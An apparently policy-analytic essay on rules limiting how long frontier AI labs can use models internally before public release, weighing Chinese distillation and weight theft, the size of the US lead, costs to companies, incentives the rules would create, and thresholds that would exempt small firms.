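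Fable 5 had a filter against distillation, but it may not have been enough. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. Fable 5 had first appeared six weeks earlier and had been on sale for less than four of those weeks, so if the accusation is correct, Moonshot got around the filter almost immediately.

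How much K3 owes to Fable 5 is a separate question. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington believe. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot developed its own method for coordinating swarms of AI agents. He expects stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Just Security puts more weight on copying, but says only that China's gains did not come from engineering alone.

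Blocking customers in China is difficult because so many people there want American models. Uren describes a grey market whose customers include students, professors and programmers as well as AI companies. Middlemen register accounts in bulk, supply foreign telephone numbers and forge identity documents. If a forgery fails, they travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the identity check in person. Users pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because some middlemen also sell records of the conversations to companies that want to train on them.

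Stricter identity checks would do more to make distillation expensive than to prevent it, and they would annoy honest customers. Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He wants the government to impose sanctions for the fraud instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened such sanctions on 21 July, but Uren doubts they will come. In June, the administration held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

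### The American lead over China

The most common objection to slowing American AI is that China would win. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are 4 to 8 months ahead. If they stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up. That is longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, and they would have no new ones to learn from.

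Together, the two estimates imply that without American help China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of its present speed. At its present speed, it covers the distance to today's American frontier in 4 to 8 months, and alone it would take 12. These are rough judgements, but if they are anywhere near right, each month of American delay would shorten the United States' lead by much less than a month.

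A simple rule of thumb follows. If a 12-month halt would use up the whole lead, then

share of the lead used up ≈ delay in months / 12

Gould and Bostock project a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait, which would use up about a third of the lead, and 37 days from a 14-day wait, which would use up about a tenth. A cap on computing power that delayed progress by a year would use up all of it. The rule depends on China slowing down in proportion and gaining no other advantage, such as more chips. It also depends on progress being steady, although a month may matter far more late in an intelligence explosion.

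Faster public release would have the opposite effect, since it gives Chinese companies better models to learn from. For an ability that a competitor can only copy,

distance behind the internal frontier = lag before release + time needed to copy

Mythos Preview went into wide internal use at Anthropic 15 weeks before Fable 5 was released. Six weeks after the release, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5. On these dates, the copy came 21 weeks after Anthropic's first wide internal use. With no lag, it would have come after six. A competitor could gain at most those 15 weeks, because nothing shows that K3 matched Fable 5 and because Moonshot did much of the work itself. Still, if the lead is only 4 to 8 months, losing up to 15 weeks of it would be a large loss.

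The effect on China therefore depends heavily on the type of rule. A waiting period that doesn't change release dates slows American research and so delays the models that China copies. A release deadline shortens the lag without slowing research much. Patel's rule does some of both, because American researchers must wait 90 days, while anyone with a grey-market account can use the model during that time. The refusals he would allow in the public version would protect most of the advantage if they worked, but they would have to be much harder to get around than Fable 5's distillation filter seems to have been.

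Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* also argues that copying undermines American controls on chip exports, and that people then mistake China's copied progress for proof that the controls don't work. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Amodei rejects a pause in AI development because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his reasons and agrees with them. They are that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead would allow, so an agreement with China is probably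 necessary. The two positions do not conflict over a 60- or 90-day wait, because the lead looks long enough for that, though far too short for the slowdown Lifland wants.

The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close, and that China might also decide to slow down. A clause that suspends the limit when the US lead gets too short would make speeding up easier. But it would also give companies a reason to exaggerate China's progress, and would remove the limit when the race was most dangerous.

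### Theft of unreleased models

Stealing a model's weights is better than distilling it, because the thief gets all of its abilities and none of its filters. Delaney and Acharya pointed out in AI Frontiers that a country that wants to reach the frontier rather than follow it has to steal models before their release. They also worried that an intruder who can reach a model during training could sabotage it, and that the damage could spread to every later model it helps build.

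Delaney and Acharya use a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. Level 1 is enough to stop amateur hackers, and level 5 should withstand the best attackers in the world. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Those examples are old, but the AI Futures Project still wrote in August 2026 that American companies were far from able to keep out a foreign state.

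If a foreign laboratory stole a model during a waiting period, it could use the copy for AI research immediately, while the company that trained the model would still have to wait. A public-first rule has a different weakness. A model on general sale has to run on many more machines, some owned by cloud partners, and each machine needs protection.

But a slower pace could make theft less harmful. If companies race ahead with poor security, China may get the most advanced models almost as soon as they exist. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slowing down while quickly improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous stage. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect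 their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence midway through its development, leaving the American companies unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

A law could require a company to keep a model awaiting release on isolated machines that only testers can reach. This would protect the model while nobody outside the company has it, but testers would work more slowly and couldn't see how it behaves with internet access. Delaney and Acharya thought level 5 too expensive for any single company and wanted the government to help, for example by sharing intelligence about attackers.

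### Holding the internal model back

A limit would delay useful research, including safety research if the law does not exempt it, and the length of the delay would depend on the rule. A ban on all internal use would also stop a company from using the model to look for flaws in other people's software. That loss would be smaller than the number of flaws suggests. In May 2026 Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws in open-source software that it had not yet reported, and maintainers already had hundreds of reports without a patch, so a few weeks' less scanning would hardly have changed how much they repaired. But Mozilla, which fixes its own code, repaired everything it found in Firefox 150, so a later start would have delayed its repairs.

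An exemption for defence would keep most of this benefit. Outside partners could do much of the work, as in Project Glasswing, so a law would not have to give the company's AI researchers access to the model. But a model finds flaws in the same way whether its user is defending or attacking, and some of the software worth defending is the company's own training software. An engineer who uses the model to search that software for security holes will also learn where it is slow.

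The cost of leaving a finished model idle is easier to calculate. In August 2025, training the largest models cost nearly $1 billion each, according to AI Frontiers. If such a model is worth using for ten months before a better one replaces it, a company that left it unused for two months would lose a fifth of its investment, or about $200 million. But none of the main proposals requires a company to leave a model completely unused. Under Amodei's waiting period, the company could sell the model from the first day, and the chips its researchers would have used could serve customers or run the previous model. For Anthropic, a wait that applied only to research would affect at most the company's own use of Claude, which is about a third of the total according to the leaked letter that AdamYedidia quotes.

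No one has published an estimate of how much money a waiting period would cost a company. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's voluntary steps. Its share price rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the postponement of its next pretraining run, Parekh reports for Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as the shares had fallen below their issue price of $83 the week before, but it counts against the idea that any slowdown would frighten investors away.

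The larger commercial risk is falling behind a competitor. Unlike a voluntary wait, a law that binds every American frontier developer removes much of that risk within the country.

### Behaviour that a limit would reward

Companies will adapt to a limit, and some of the adaptations would make things worse. The remedies also have costs.

| What a company might do | Rule that rewards it | Remedy | What the remedy gives up |
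|---|---|---|---|
| Release a poorly tested model to start the count | 90 days of public use first | Start the count only when outside testers approve the safeguards | A starting date that anyone can check |
| Train for longer before first use, so that each model is a bigger jump | Release deadline | Require release at regular intervals, whatever is ready | Time to finish difficult safety work |
| Release many small updates | Any rule that exempts small advances | Add up the updates since the last full review | Quick repairs, if they count as updates |
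| Move AI research to a foreign subsidiary | Any national rule | Apply the rule to the whole corporate group | Easy inspection |

The first of these is the most worrying for Patel's rule. Releasing a model a day sooner also lets the company's researchers use it a day sooner. Under pressure from a competitor, a company might release a model with crude filters and improve them during the 90 days, leaving customers to bear the risk of the unfinished version. Requiring approval by outside testers would prevent this, but slow testers could then hold up a company's research, so a company could reasonably demand a time limit for their decision.

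Fewer, larger releases would surprise everyone outside the company. Mythos Preview was about eight points ahead of Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's index, and defenders had to cope with the whole difference at once. Small, frequent releases make each jump smaller, but they leave outside testers less time for each version. A competitor can also switch to the newest version within a day, as the MiniMax campaign showed.

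Companies might move work abroad to avoid a limit, but this problem is hypothetical so far. A frontier developer cannot easily move the enormous datacentres it depends on, and a law could cover any use of the model by the company or its affiliates, wherever they are. However, inspectors would need access to foreign datacentres, which a government hoping to attract the industry might refuse. An international agreement would remove the incentive to move but take much longer to set up.

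### Leaders and smaller companies

Many of the costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one. A classifier for dangerous biology takes about as much work for a million users as for a hundred million, and an embedded evaluator needs a similar amount of help from staff in either case. A leading company can spread these costs over billions of dollars in sales, while a startup may have to take people away from research.

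A waiting period can also delay a newcomer more than a leader, because the time lost depends on how much better the new model is than the previous one. If a leader's previous model lets its researchers work 90% as fast as the new one, they lose six days during a 60-day wait. A newcomer that has just reached the frontier in one large step may have a previous model that lets its researchers work only half as fast, so they would lose 30 days. The newcomer could make up for this by using another company's public model, if the terms of sale allowed it.

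Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, would exempt small companies. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The proposal concerns testing and security, but a limit on the gap could use the same thresholds. Lawfare notes that startups dispute that an exemption based on revenue frees them from the burden. This may be because many of them build their products on frontier models, so a rule for large companies affects them through prices, filters and terms of use.

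Thresholds based on money could also miss a company that the limit ought to cover. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligence, so a revenue threshold would not cover it before then, and it would be exempt while it spent less than $1 billion on research. It would be safer to base the exemption on capability. The law could exempt any model that scores below the best model any company has released publicly, since a company that uses such a model privately has nothing that outsiders cannot buy. The regulator would then have to test small companies' models as well, at least often enough to notice when one of them was about to reach the frontier.
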